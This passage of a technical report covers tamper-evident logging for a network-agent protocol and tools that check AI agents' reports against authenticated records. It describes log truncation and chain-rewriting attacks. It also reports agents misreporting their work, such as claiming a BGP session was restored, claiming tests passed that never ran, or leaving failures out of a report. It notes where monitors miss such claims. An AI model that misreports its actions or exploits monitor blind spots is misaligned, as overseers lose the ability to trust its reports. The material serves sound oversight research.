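In the May revision, Howard answered the threat of a compromised collector partly by stating that the chain database was append-only. The software keeps the chain in an ordinary SQLite database file, so "append-only" means only that the collector's program adds rows without changing or deleting old ones. An administrator, or an intruder with the same access, can open the file with a different program and edit or delete any row.

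Commercial products can have a similar weakness. Crosby and Wallach note in the slides for their 2009 paper, *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, that the security of "write only" appliances depends on their working correctly. Schneier and Kelsey explained in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) that no cryptographic method can prevent someone from deleting a log entry. Preventing deletion requires a physical medium such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They cite Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

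A hash chain can help someone who checks the file detect an administrator's edit, but it can't prevent the edit. The edit can go undetected if the administrator can recompute the chain and nobody else has kept an old chain head. In VIRP, recomputing the chain requires the chain key, which is on the same host. The aiAuthZ chain uses no key, so full access to the database is enough to recompute it.

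### Keys that change after every entry

Someone who steals VIRP's chain key at 14:30 can rewrite entries from 14:00, because the same key authenticated them. Schneier and Kelsey designed a log that protects the earlier entries. The logging machine shares a starting key, A₀, with a trusted machine elsewhere. After writing each entry, it computes a new key from the old one:

Aᵢ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash" ‖ Aᵢ)

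It then destroys the old key. Nobody knows a practical way to reverse the hash, so a thief who finds A₆ can compute A₇ and all later keys but not A₅.

In the BGP case, the machine would authenticate entry 5 with A₅. An intruder who broke in afterwards would find only A₆, so they could delete entry 5 but couldn't make a valid MAC for a replacement that pointed to "Established". The trusted machine can derive every key from A₀, so it could check the log the next time the two machines were in contact.

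The method doesn't protect entries written after a break-in, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes. An intruder who breaks in after the machine writes an entry but before it replaces the key can forge that entry too. The trusted machine must also be honest and secure, because anyone with A₀ can forge the whole log.

VIRP could change its chain key in the same way. This would protect old entries from someone who later took over the collector, but every program that checks the MACs would need the starting key and could forge entries from the beginning. Signatures would avoid this problem. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes an email in which Kelsey credits Jason Holt with extending the idea to signatures and calls the result far more practical.

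### Checking one entry with a Merkle tree

To check an old entry in a hash chain against a trusted copy of the newest chain head, an auditor needs that entry and every entry after it, because the newest digest depends on all of them. Crosby and Wallach calculated that proving a randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million events would take an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 MB. With their tree-based log, the proof took about 3 KB.

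Their design builds on the Merkle tree, in which software hashes the entries, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give exact rules for a similar tree. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that lets website owners look for security certificates issued in their name without their knowledge. Its trees use two formulas:

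leaf = H(0x00 ‖ entry)

node = H(0x01 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

The extra byte at the front distinguishes log entries from nodes. Without it, someone could join the two hashes that make up a node and present the result as a log entry with a valid hash.

Suppose the BGP log has grown to eight entries. L1 to L8 are the leaf hashes, and N56, for example, is the node that combines L5 and L6:

```
                    root
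              /              \
         N1234                N5678
        /     \              /     \
     N12       N34        N56       N78
    /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
   L1   L2   L3   L4    L5   L6   L7   L8
```

An auditor who has the root and wants to check entry 5 needs the entry itself and three hashes: L6, N78 and N1234. With these, the auditor can work up to the root:

1. Hash entry 5 to get L5.
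2. Combine L5 with L6 to get N56.
3. Combine N56 with N78 to get N5678.
4. Combine N1234 with N5678 and compare the result with the root.

If the log's keeper had replaced entry 5 with one that pointed to "Established", L5 and every hash above it would be different, so the auditor's result wouldn't match the root. The sibling hashes the auditor uses to recompute the root form an inclusion proof, which takes up 96 bytes with SHA-256.

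The saving is small with eight entries, since a chain would require only entries 6, 7 and 8 in addition to entry 5. But each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of about a million entries needs only 20 hashes.

### Proving that a log has only grown

An inclusion proof covers one entry under one root. An auditor who returns later also needs to know that the earlier entries haven't changed. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had five entries, and the keeper now presents the root for eight. In the five-entry tree, the fifth entry had no partner, so the old root was simply

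old root = H(0x01 ‖ N1234 ‖ L5).

To connect the two roots, the keeper supplies L5, L6, N78 and N1234. The auditor recomputes the old root from N1234 and L5, then the new root from all four hashes. If both results match, the first five entries are the same in both versions of the log. Laurie and colleagues call this a consistency proof. For a log of n entries, it contains at most log₂ n + 1 hashes, with the logarithm rounded up. If a log has grown from half a million entries to a million since the auditor's last visit, the proof needs at most 21 hashes, while a hash chain would require the auditor to fetch all half a million new entries.

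A tree takes more work to update than a chain, because adding an entry may require new hashes all the way up to the root. Adding an entry to a chain takes the same small amount of work however long the chain is. Crosby and Wallach's prototype tree still handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core in 2009, and 10,500 when it didn't have to produce the signatures itself. A network agent is unlikely to need more than that.

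Crosby and Wallach consider hash chains practical for logs with few events, or where every auditor receives all the entries. VIRP's linear chain meets the second condition if one company runs the network and reads the whole log. A tree would be more useful if R2's owner wanted to check only the entry about its own session. R1's owner could supply that entry and a few hashes without revealing how often the agent had queried other devices.

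Some recent designs for agent logs use Merkle trees. *Right to History* (2026) applies the approach of Certificate Transparency to an agent's actions on a computer. *Mandato* (2026) keeps a hash chain, periodically computes a Merkle root over a batch of records, and has the root timestamped. Neither a hash chain nor a Merkle tree can reveal an event that never reached the log, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) acknowledges this limit by listing completeness as a non-goal.

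### Erasing secrets from a permanent log

A router's replies can contain secrets. A full configuration can include password hashes, keys for encrypted links and the shared strings that monitoring tools use to log in. A list of failed logins may contain a password that somebody typed into the username field. VIRP's collector must authenticate every reply unedited, so these secrets become part of the evidence, and there may later be good reasons to delete them.

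Encryption can limit who reads the log entries. Schneier and Kelsey encrypt each entry with its own key, derived from Aᵢ and the entry's type. The trusted machine can release these keys one at a time, so an auditor might read BGP summaries but not configurations. The hash chain runs over the encrypted text, which lets the auditor check the links without reading any entry.

aiAuthZ goes further and erases the content. Its database stores message text, tool arguments and results in encrypted columns. The hash of each row covers digests of this content and the gateway's decision, but not the encrypted columns themselves. When a row passes its retention period, the software empties those columns, marks the row as redacted and adds a record of the redaction to the chain. The row and its digests stay in place, so every link still verifies.

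Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure, a term that usually means destroying the key to encrypted data. aiAuthZ instead deletes the encrypted data and keeps the master key, so anyone with that key could still read the content from an old backup of the database. Encrypting each row with its own key, and destroying that key at the end of the retention period, would make the backups unreadable too.

As with VIRP's command digests, a reader can also guess the erased content, hash each guess and look for a match. If only a short password in a router's configuration has changed, someone with an old copy of the configuration might recover the new password this way. Hashing the content together with a long random value, and deleting that value with the content, would prevent this.

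A VIRP operator could erase replies in a similar way, because the chain entries contain only digests. But if the operator erased the reply behind entry 5, the log would show only that the collector had recorded some observation at that time. Nobody could use the log to contradict the agent's claim of "now Established", or recompute the observation's tag, which requires the full reply. An engineer who had kept a copy of the reply could still match it to the digest. If nobody had kept one, the operator could destroy inconvenient evidence while following the retention policy.

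Crosby and Wallach describe a way to restrict what the log's keeper can delete. The program that submits an entry can mark it as important. Each node in the tree then carries the mark if anything beneath it does, and the hashes cover the marks. The keeper can delete a group of unmarked entries, keep the hash at the top of that group, and prove that no marked entry was among them. A network operator might mark every change and every refusal, and let routine queries expire. The scheme relies on the submitting program, which in VIRP would be the collector, to mark entries correctly.

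## Independent verification of the chain

A log can pass every internal check even if its newest entries are missing, and someone with the chain key can forge a log that passes too. To detect either, an outsider needs a chain head that the log's keeper can't change. Suppose the owner of R2, the neighbouring router in the BGP case, hires an auditor to find out what happened.

### What the auditor receives and checks

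R1's owner runs the collector and gives the auditor the five log entries, each followed by its digest and MAC. The auditor also gets the observations behind entries 1, 2 and 5, the request and approval for the reset, and the session's handshake. To check these records, the auditor needs the observation key, the chain key and the approvers' public keys. The observation and chain keys are secret, and an auditor who has both could also forge records. The auditor should get the public keys from the approvers themselves, because an intruder could have added a public key to the collector's list.

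Howard specifies most of the checks separately. The table puts them in a workable order.

| Check | What the auditor does | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keys | Confirms whose keys they are and when they were in use | The later checks can't show who made a record |
| 2. Encoding | Reads each entry under the draft's rules, and rejects unknown types and leftover bytes | Damage, different software, or an entry built to have two readings |
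| 3. Links | Recomputes each digest and compares it with the copy in the next entry | Someone edited, removed, inserted or moved an entry |
| 4. Sequence numbers | Confirms that they rise | Entries are repeated or out of order |
| 5. Chain MACs | Recomputes each MAC with the chain key | Someone without the key changed the entry, or the auditor has the wrong key |
| 6. Observations | Compares each observation's hash with its log entry, then checks its tag, device and command digest | The stored reply changed, or it belongs to another session, device or command |
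| 7. Approvals | Compares the signature, command, device and expiry time with the change that ran | The change had no valid approval, or the operator withheld it |
| 8. Chain head | Looks in the log for a head that another party stored | Someone shortened or rewrote the log |

If all eight checks pass, the auditor knows that holders of the right keys made these records and that nobody has changed the entries up to the stored head since the other party received that head. A failure doesn't prove fraud, since an outdated key or a damaged file can also cause one. A useful verification program therefore reports which check failed instead of just "invalid".

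Honest records from Howard's current software would fail check 2 because of their JSON format, and v2 observations would also fail check 6 because the handshake lacks the generation number. For v1 observations, check 6 can cover only the hash and the tag.

### Two attacks that the log alone doesn't reveal

The simpler attack is truncation, which requires no key. R1's owner gives the auditor only entries 1 to 4, so the log ends with the successful reset and nothing in it contradicts "now Established". The four entries are genuine, so their digests, links, numbers and MACs all pass. An alert auditor might ask for the fresh observation that VIRP requires after every change, but if the owner had stopped at entry 2, the auditor would have no such clue.

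The other attack is to rewrite the chain, which requires the chain key. Suppose someone wants to hide the reset altogether. They delete entries 3 and 4, renumber entry 5 as entry 3 and put d₂ in its "previous digest" field. Writing E₃′ for the altered entry, they then compute

d₃′ = SHA-256(E₃′) and t₃′ = HMAC-SHA256(chain key, E₃′).

The new log has three entries, in which the router is Idle twice and nobody acts on it. The links and MACs match because the forger has recomputed them. The last observation still has its original tag, so the forger doesn't need the observation key. An approver who kept a copy of the approval could show that something was missing. But the log would pass checks 2 to 6, and there would be nothing in it for check 7 to apply to.

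### Anchoring the chain head

Anchoring means storing chain heads with a party, or in a medium, that the log's keeper doesn't control. If the collector had sent d₅ to such a party, both the truncated log and the rewritten one would fail check 8, because neither contains an entry whose digest is d₅. The truncated log ends in d₄ and the rewritten one in d₃′. If the collector had also anchored d₄, a verifier could tell the two attacks apart, because d₄ appears in the truncated log but not in the rewritten one.

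An anchor protects only the entries that came before it. If the collector anchors its log on the hour and writes entry 5 at 14:04, an intruder with the chain key has until 15:00 to replace all five entries. The 15:00 anchor would then commit to the false version. If the 15:00 anchor had already committed to the true entries, replacing them would be detectable. The longest period that someone can rewrite undetected is therefore the interval between anchors, plus any delay before the outside party accepts the new head.

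Anchoring more often adds overhead and makes the collector depend on an outside service. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) suggests matching the interval to the risk. Routine messages can wait for a periodic batch, while approvals, privilege changes and calls to external tools may need anchoring immediately. On a network, the collector could anchor its log after each request for a change, each outcome and each follow-up observation.

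The auditor must also know when to expect an anchor. Otherwise an intruder could stop sending anchors, and the gap would look like a fault at the outside service. Howard leaves the format of the anchors, their schedule and the response to a missing one for later work. He says this work must be done before anyone can claim that the chain shows a record doesn't exist. Even then, the chain could show only that nobody had removed an anchored entry, not that the collector had recorded every event.

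A keeper could also maintain two chains from the start, each with a valid anchor, and show one to R2's owner and the other to a regulator. The owner and the regulator could discover this by comparing chain heads or by looking in a place where all of the collector's anchors are visible.

### Whom the auditor has to trust

R1's owner could send each chain head to R2's owner, who has good reason to keep it. That would settle most disputes between the two companies, but a third party would have to trust R2's owner. The table compares three services that a third party might accept.

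| Service | How it fixes a chain head | Whom the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted timestamp | An authority signs the hash together with the current time | The authority, for both its clock and its signing key |
| Transparency log with witnesses | A public log adds the head to a Merkle tree, and outside witnesses sign each new root | Enough of the witnesses not to help the log deceive people |
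| Public blockchain | A transaction puts the hash into a block that many computers store | Whoever could together replace old blocks, not to do so |

RFC 3161 trusted timestamps are the simplest to use. The timestamping authority sees only a hash, so it learns nothing about the network. But a dishonest authority, or anyone who stole its signing key, could backdate a forged log. The authority also doesn't have to publish what it signs, so timestamps alone don't reveal whether the log's keeper is keeping two versions of the chain.

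A transparency log lets anyone look up all the heads that a collector has submitted. The log's operator might still show different people different trees. Witnesses help prevent this because each one stores the last root it signed and asks for a consistency proof before signing the next. If an auditor requires signatures from k of n witnesses, any two conflicting roots that both meet this threshold must share at least 2k − n signers, and an honest witness would not sign both. One dishonest witness may therefore be enough to deceive the auditor if the threshold is three of five, but it takes at least three if the threshold is four of five.

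Brömme prefers a blockchain because whoever runs the agents doesn't control it. A blockchain anchor shows that a hash existed no later than when the network finally accepted the transaction, which may be well after the event. The order of transactions can also depend on fees and network delays, so investigators still need the log's own sequence numbers. Brömme proposes an architecture but doesn't test it. For two network operators and an auditor, a blockchain seems more complex than necessary, since a few independent witnesses would give much the same protection.

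### SCITT

The IETF has a general design for transparency logs called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). It published the architecture in June 2026 as RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard, which is the entry level of its standards track. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, had software suppliers mainly in mind, but the design accepts signed statements on any subject. Registering a chain head would work like this:

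1. R1's owner, the "issuer", signs a statement such as "this collector's log has five entries and ends in d₅".
2. The owner's software logs in to a transparency service and submits the statement.
3. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, which is its set of rules for admission.
4. The service adds the statement to its append-only log.
5. The service returns a receipt.

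A SCITT receipt is a signed proof that a statement is in the log. It is not a record of a tool call. The receipt contains an inclusion proof, and anyone with the transparency service's public key can check the receipt offline. The service must also register its admission rules in the log, so an auditor can repeat the admission checks under the rules that applied at the time.

Registration shows who made a statement but doesn't show that it is true. An issuer can also choose which statements to submit, so Birkholz and colleagues advise people not to accept a statement without a receipt from a service they trust. They require each service to keep a single history, but the method depends on the log. Because receipts don't have to support consistency proofs, someone who distrusts the service would still want witnesses, or receipts from several services, which the format allows.

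VIRP's log entries carry MACs, but SCITT accepts only signed statements. The operator could leave the entries unchanged and sign only the chain heads. This would need a new signing key, because under the RFC, issuers should not use one key for more than one purpose. Howard mentions a transparency log, a countersigning witness and third-party escrow as possible places for anchors, but hasn't designed a connection to any of them. The standard programming interface for SCITT services, *SCRAPI* (2026), was still a draft in May.

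### Drafts for agent records

Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, applies the design to agents. The company that runs the agent signs a record of each "material action", such as a payment or a configuration change. An independent custodian runs the transparency service and keeps the records in a hash chain:

chain hash = SHA-256(content hash ‖ previous chain hash ‖ time of action ‖ agent ID)

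Because the formula includes the time and agent ID, an auditor can check the order of the records without seeing their contents. The sequence numbers must also be consecutive, whereas VIRP requires only that its sequence numbers increase.

In the BGP case, the reset would need a record, but the queries probably wouldn't, because reading a BGP table changes nothing and rarely involves regulated data. Entry 5, which contradicts the agent, might therefore have no record of its own.

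The custodian rejects any record that arrives more than 300 seconds after its stated capture time. The company supplies that time, so it could hold and rewrite a record for an hour before filling it in. The chain gives firmer protection, because once the custodian has admitted a record, the company can't insert another before it.

Emirdag acknowledges that the company and the custodian could together fabricate or suppress records, and that anyone relying only on that custodian's receipts would not detect it. Emirdag's draft is an individual submission, and its April revision was set to expire on 15 October 2026.

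*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for recording a whole agent session, including prompts, answers, tool calls, results and any visible reasoning. Software signs the finished record, and its owner can register it with a SCITT service. Such a record would include the agent's words "now Established", which VIRP's log doesn't contain.

The draft's first goal is to assure readers that the record matches the conversation that took place. A signature alone can't do this, because the recording software could sign a false transcript. The draft therefore uses remote attestation to provide evidence of how the software made the record. This evidence would have much the same limits as attestation on a router.

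This is also an individual draft, though it is intended to become a standard. The newest revision found, 01, is dated 31 August 2026. Others have begun to build on it. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft from May, combines SCITT with remote attestation and suggests the conversation format as one way to record what agents do.

### The formal analysis of VIRP

The auditor's checks are only as good as the protocol behind them. After Adrian Farrel's review of revision 03, Howard and Usama Sardar analysed part of VIRP with ProVerif. Their model gives an attacker full control of the network. The attacker can read, block, alter and invent messages but can't break the cryptography. Security researchers call this the Dolev-Yao model. The analysis proved two properties:

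- Secrecy: the attacker never learns the observation key or the session key.
- Injective agreement: accepted observations match the collector's one to one.

Revision 05 claimed only non-injective agreement, under which a verifier could accept one genuine observation twice. ProVerif can't directly model the software's stored count, so the stronger result assumes that the verifier never accepts a sequence number twice in a session.

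The proof also assumes that the collector and verifier are honest and that their keys are ideal secrets. It doesn't model the internal steps of session key derivation, and it omits the generation counter and several header fields. It therefore couldn't have revealed the gap in the software's handshake.

The model covers only v2 observations, so the proof doesn't apply to the software's default behaviour. The reported results also don't cover the hash chain. The second omission matters less because the argument for the chain relies on well-understood properties of hashes and MACs, and the JSON ambiguity was a flaw in the encoding rather than in the chain's design.

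Revision 05 also claimed that a second tool, Tamarin, had verified the protocol. No Tamarin model existed, and Howard withdrew the claim in revision 06. He now lists Tamarin as future work. Tamarin can represent a stored counter that changes, so it might prove what the ProVerif model assumes. The ProVerif files are public and anyone can rerun them. Howard is correcting comments in them that overstate how closely the model follows the code.

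### Evidence that has to last for years

A dispute over the BGP reset might reach an auditor in 2036. By then the approver's key will probably have expired, and someone may have stolen it. A signature doesn't prove when it was made, so a thief could sign a false approval and date it 2026. An anchor or timestamp from 2026 would show which approvals existed before the theft. Without one, the auditor would have to doubt every approval signed with that key. SCITT leaves it to others to revoke stolen keys, although the RFC suggests that a service whose own key is stolen could roll its log back to an earlier point and issue new receipts.

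Anchors could also ease VIRP's problem with old MAC keys, which a verifier needs to check observations but could also use to forge them. The operator could retire an observation key, anchor the log, and then give the key to the auditor. The auditor could then check every old observation made with that key. They could also forge one, but its digest wouldn't appear in the anchored log. The operator would have to replace the key everywhere before releasing it, and observations too long for VIRP's chain would get no protection. Howard doesn't propose this, but it wouldn't require changing the observation format.

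Timestamps age as well, because they usually depend on signatures. RFC 4998, an IETF standard from 2007, describes two kinds of renewal:

- If the authority's key or signature method is nearing the end of its life, the archive gets a new timestamp that covers the old one.
- If the hash function is weakening, the archive hashes the original data again with a stronger function and timestamps the new hashes together with the old timestamps.

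Either kind of renewal must happen before the old method fails, because afterwards nobody can tell a genuine record from a forged one. Rehashing also requires the original data, so an operator who had erased the reply behind entry 5 and kept only its SHA-256 digest couldn't fully renew that evidence.

This became more urgent on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. Those standards use different mathematics, chosen to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

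The statement doesn't show whether any part of VIRP is affected. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are affected. If he is right, VIRP's approvals and shared records are affected, and so are the records in Emirdag's draft, because they all use elliptic-curve signatures. VIRP's observations and log entries use only hashes and MACs, so they may stay secure longer, although they are weaker in other ways. Brömme notes that NIST still approves SHA-256.

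ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards, is the obvious replacement, and Emirdag names it as a candidate for the custodian's receipts. Its smallest signatures are 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519. That hardly matters for an occasional approval or anchor, but if the collector signed every observation, entry 1's signature would be several times the size of its 412-byte reply.

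Newer algorithms can fail too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was at risk. Otto reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) that on 2 December the US National Security Agency advised moving faster to quantum-resistant encryption and building systems that can change algorithms.

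In Emirdag's format, a special record marks the switch to a new algorithm, and the custodian keeps the old public keys so that auditors can still check earlier records. VIRP's log entries have a field that names the hash function used for each observation, but SHA-256 is the only permitted value.

An operator can protect existing records without waiting for a new version of VIRP. The newest chain head commits to every earlier entry, so one timestamp with a post-quantum signature would cover the whole log as long as SHA-256 remains secure. It would cover the approvals too, if the log contains their digests. The operator would need to get the timestamp before anyone can forge the old signatures.

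## Comparing the agent's report with the record

The log in the BGP case can pass all eight of the auditor's checks even when half of the agent's report, "session reset, now Established", is false. Cryptography protects the log entries, which don't include the agent's report. None of the seven "trust primitives" in the August draft of VIRP compares the agent's text with the log, so someone has to check each claim against the log separately.

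### Matching claims to entries

Suppose the agent had written a longer report, as agents usually do: "Session reset, now Established. A password mismatch had brought it down. No other neighbours were affected." The comparison takes four steps:

1. Split the report into claims that can each be true or false on their own.
2. Link each claim to the authenticated entries that bear on it.
3. Compare the claim with those entries, including the device and the time.
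4. Mark whatever the entries don't settle as inference, if the agent reasoned from recorded facts, or as unsupported, if it had nothing to reason from.

| Claim | What the log contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Session reset | Entry 4: the router accepted the command | Supported |
| Now Established | Entry 5: the neighbour is still Idle | Contradicted |
| A password mismatch had brought it down | Nothing about passwords; entries 1 and 2 fit this cause and several others | Inference |
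| No other neighbours were affected | Entries 1 and 5, whose full text lists R1's other neighbours | Depends on the rest of each reply |

The second step is easy to get wrong because the collector also has an observation from 13:40, when the session was still up. A program that accepted any matching record could use that observation to approve "now Established". To check a claim about "now", the program needs the newest observation of that session.

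Entry 4 can't support "now Established" either, even if the reset worked. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) argue in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that a claim about an outcome needs a record of the action that verified it. In one of the coding sessions they studied, an agent reported "All tests pass" when it had searched the test files but never run them.

### NabaOS

Abhinaba Basu's NabaOS, which *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* introduced in March 2026, automates this comparison. Its receipts contain these fields:

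- an identifier and the name of the tool
- SHA-256 hashes of the input and the raw output
- the number of results
- selected facts from the output, such as an email's sender and subject
- the time and duration of the call
- an HMAC tag

According to the printed formula, the tag covers the identifier, the tool's name, both hashes and the time. It omits the number of results and the facts, although Basu writes that a changed count would invalidate the tag. The model can't edit stored receipts, so the omission hardly affects a live check. A later auditor should recompute the count and the facts from the raw output, whose hash the tag covers.

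After each tool call, the harness gives the model the output, the receipt's identifier, and an instruction to label each factual claim with a type and a supporting receipt. Basu took the types from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classifies sources of knowledge. The examples in the table apply these types to the BGP case.

| Type of claim | What NabaOS checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
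| Direct output | The receipt exists, its tag is valid, and its counts and facts match | "The neighbour is Idle" |
| Inference | The premises appear in a receipt | "A password mismatch had brought it down" |
| Comparison | The comparison is valid (Basu doesn't explain how) | "R1 has fewer routes than R2" |
| Outside source | The agent fetched the source | "The vendor's manual recommends a reset" |
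| Absence | The tool returned no results | "No neighbours are down" |
| Ungrounded | Nothing, so it flags the claim | "The session should be stable from now on" |

To test the system, Basu built 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. The response was correct in 600 of them. Each of the other 1,200 contained one of six kinds of injected error, with 200 scenarios per kind.

| Injected error | Detected |
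|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference stated as fact | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

Basu gives the overall detection rate as 91%, but six equal groups with these rates average 87%. The rates also don't correspond to whole numbers of scenarios, since 94.2% of 200 is 188.4. The discrepancies may have an innocent explanation, such as averaging over several runs, but the paper doesn't give one, so the figures are best treated as approximate. NabaOS still did much better than the strongest alternative tested, a small classifier that caught 68%, and added less than 15 milliseconds per response.

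NabaOS also raised false alarms on 4% of the correct responses. If most reports are correct, false alarms could make up a large share of all alarms. For example, if 50 of 1,000 reports contained an error, a checker with these rates would catch about 45 of them and wrongly flag about 38 correct ones, so nearly half its alarms would be false.

The larger weakness is that NabaOS relies on the model to label its own claims. About 92% of Claude's responses included the labels, compared with 88% for GPT-4 and 85% for open-weight models. NabaOS treats an unlabelled response as entirely ungrounded, which is cautious but not very informative. A model can also label a guess as direct output. Even without labels, the software can catch an invented call or a wrong count, so it would have had a good chance of catching the firewall policies that Howard's AI invented. It is much less able to catch a misleading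 paraphrase of a real reply.

Basu's injected errors were also simple edits to correct responses, such as changing "3 emails" to "5 emails". The network agents that Tseng and colleagues tested made a subtler mistake when they blamed a real but harmless condition for a fault that didn't exist.

### Epistemic Guard

Maxwell's Epistemic Guard, from November 2026, compares the model's finished reply with receipts signed by the guard's proxy, and needs no labels from the model. Each receipt records whether the tool ran and whether it succeeded, so a rejected or crashed call can't support a claim of finished work.

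The check first uses a small language classifier to look for clauses that claim a completed change, and a set of rules to exclude negations, conditionals and quotations. It then looks for a successful receipt with the same kind of action and the same target. If it finds none, it marks the passage and asks the agent to try again.

Epistemic Guard would require a receipt for a successful reset to support the claim "Session reset." The claim "Now Established" describes a reading rather than an action, so on its own it would probably pass unchecked. Epistemic Guard is therefore better suited to catching invented changes than false accounts of a network's state.

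The software classified 93.2% of 250 test replies correctly. It missed 4 of 122 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 13 of 128 acceptable replies. Without receipts, accuracy fell to 84.8%. Two language models used as judges, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, scored about 87% and 86% and took over four times as long. The test favours the software a little, because Maxwell wrote some of the cases and adjusted the matching rules after fixing the test set.

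Maxwell also ran 60 live exchanges through the proxy. The software caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but wrongly flagged 13 of 34 good replies (38%). Six of these false alarms involved tools whose names it didn't recognise. A tool for resetting BGP sessions could well have the same problem until someone configured it. The other seven involved replies of the form "attempted X, but failed". Maxwell accepts a high rate of false alarms because each leads to only one retry, while a missed fabrication can corrupt later work. This reasoning is less convincing when the flagged sentence is an honest admission of failure, because the agent might remove it when it retries.

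Maxwell writes that NabaOS doesn't check replies against receipts, which contradicts Basu's paper. Maxwell cites the NabaOS software rather than the paper, so the published code may lack this check.

### Replies in free text

Both systems work best when a tool returns labelled fields, but routers often return text formatted for people. In Cisco's BGP summary, one column shows the session's state while the session is down and the number of routes received once it is up. The word "Established" doesn't appear for a working session, so a program that searched for that word would reject a true report that the session was up.

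A parser that knows the format can fix this for common commands. Howard's draft includes a shared structure for output from Cisco, Fortinet and Linux systems. But the parser has to work on a copy of the reply, and a valid tag on the original doesn't show that the parser read it correctly, so an auditor still needs the original text.

Another approach is to have the agent point to the passage it used. *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026) describes receipts that contain a hash of the source, the position of the passage and a quotation. *Preventing Data Hallucinations in Agentic AI for Optical Network Troubleshooting* (2026) demonstrates an agent that cites pieces of telemetry for its claims about what caused a fault. These references save the reader a search, but an agent can cite a real passage that doesn't support its claim.

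Judging whether the passage supports the claim often requires a language model, and the results vary widely. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge the claims that simple rules couldn't match. On a sample of 99, the model found support for 67% and a human reader for 36%, so they drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, had more success with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. Their FaithDetector found 87.0% of the claims that human annotators had marked as false or unsupported, and 90.9% of its alarms were correct. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found 59.7%. FaithDetector's instructions listed typical errors to look for, such as crediting a result to the wrong version of a program. Its score may be somewhat too high because, as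 Yang and colleagues acknowledge, their annotations could share errors with the detector.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a system in which one model investigates and proposes claims, each with the exact location of its evidence. Software compares exact values, and a separate model judges looser claims after seeing only the claim and the cited passage. This separation is meant to keep the investigator's reasoning from influencing the judge. In tests on a personal assistant, Sauron caught 97% of injected failures and raised false alarms on 2% of clean runs.

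Sauron also compares the agent's actions with the final state of the system. It caught every case in which a save by the agent had silently failed, while two rival checkers with the full transcript did worse than guessing. Entries 4 and 5 likewise show an action and the state after it, and a checker that stopped at the successful reset would miss the Idle session.

### Claims that rest on many entries

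No single entry can establish why the BGP session failed. To support a diagnosis of mismatched passwords, the engineer would want an authentication error in R1's log, the settings from both routers, and a test that could have ruled it out. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* recommends at least one such test before any change that could affect much of a network.

A successful repair may not reveal the cause either. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that blamed one audio component for a silent program. A later workaround restored the sound but bypassed several components at once, so it didn't show which was at fault. Similarly, if an engineer corrected the password and restarted the router together, the session's return wouldn't show which change had restored it.

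A claim about a whole network, such as "All 35 routers are healthy", needs 35 recent observations and a list of the routers made beforehand. Without the list, the agent could leave out a faulty router and call the other 34 the whole network. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) distinguishes between sufficiency, which means the evidence determines whether the claim is true, and coverage, which means the evidence includes every case that should be there.

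They tested this on simulated trades between AI buyers and sellers. An ordinary signed receipt couldn't settle any of their 12 kinds of claim, because it omitted details such as the buyer's private valuation. In a later run, they committed to a list of 30 trades before starting. When they withheld one final receipt, the software returned "inconclusive" instead of passing the remaining 29. VIRP's v1 observations may also omit necessary details, such as which router a reading came from.

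### True statements that mislead

The agent could also have written, "The interface is up and the reset went through." Entries 2 and 4 support both claims, yet most engineers would conclude that the session was working again. A check that starts from the report can't catch this, because the report never mentions entry 5.

The check therefore also has to look for logged actions that the report leaves out. NabaOS can list receipts that a response doesn't mention, but most omissions are harmless. In the 5,115 coding sessions for which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured omissions, the typical log held 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about 9% of the actions, so an alarm for every unmentioned action would be useless.

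A narrower rule could work for networks. The report would have to mention every failed query, every refused command and the latest observation of anything the agent had tried to change. The last condition would require it to mention entry 5. The rule would also discourage agents from avoiding errors by saying less, which Yang and colleagues see as a risk in any scheme that penalises only false claims.

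### "Nothing was wrong"

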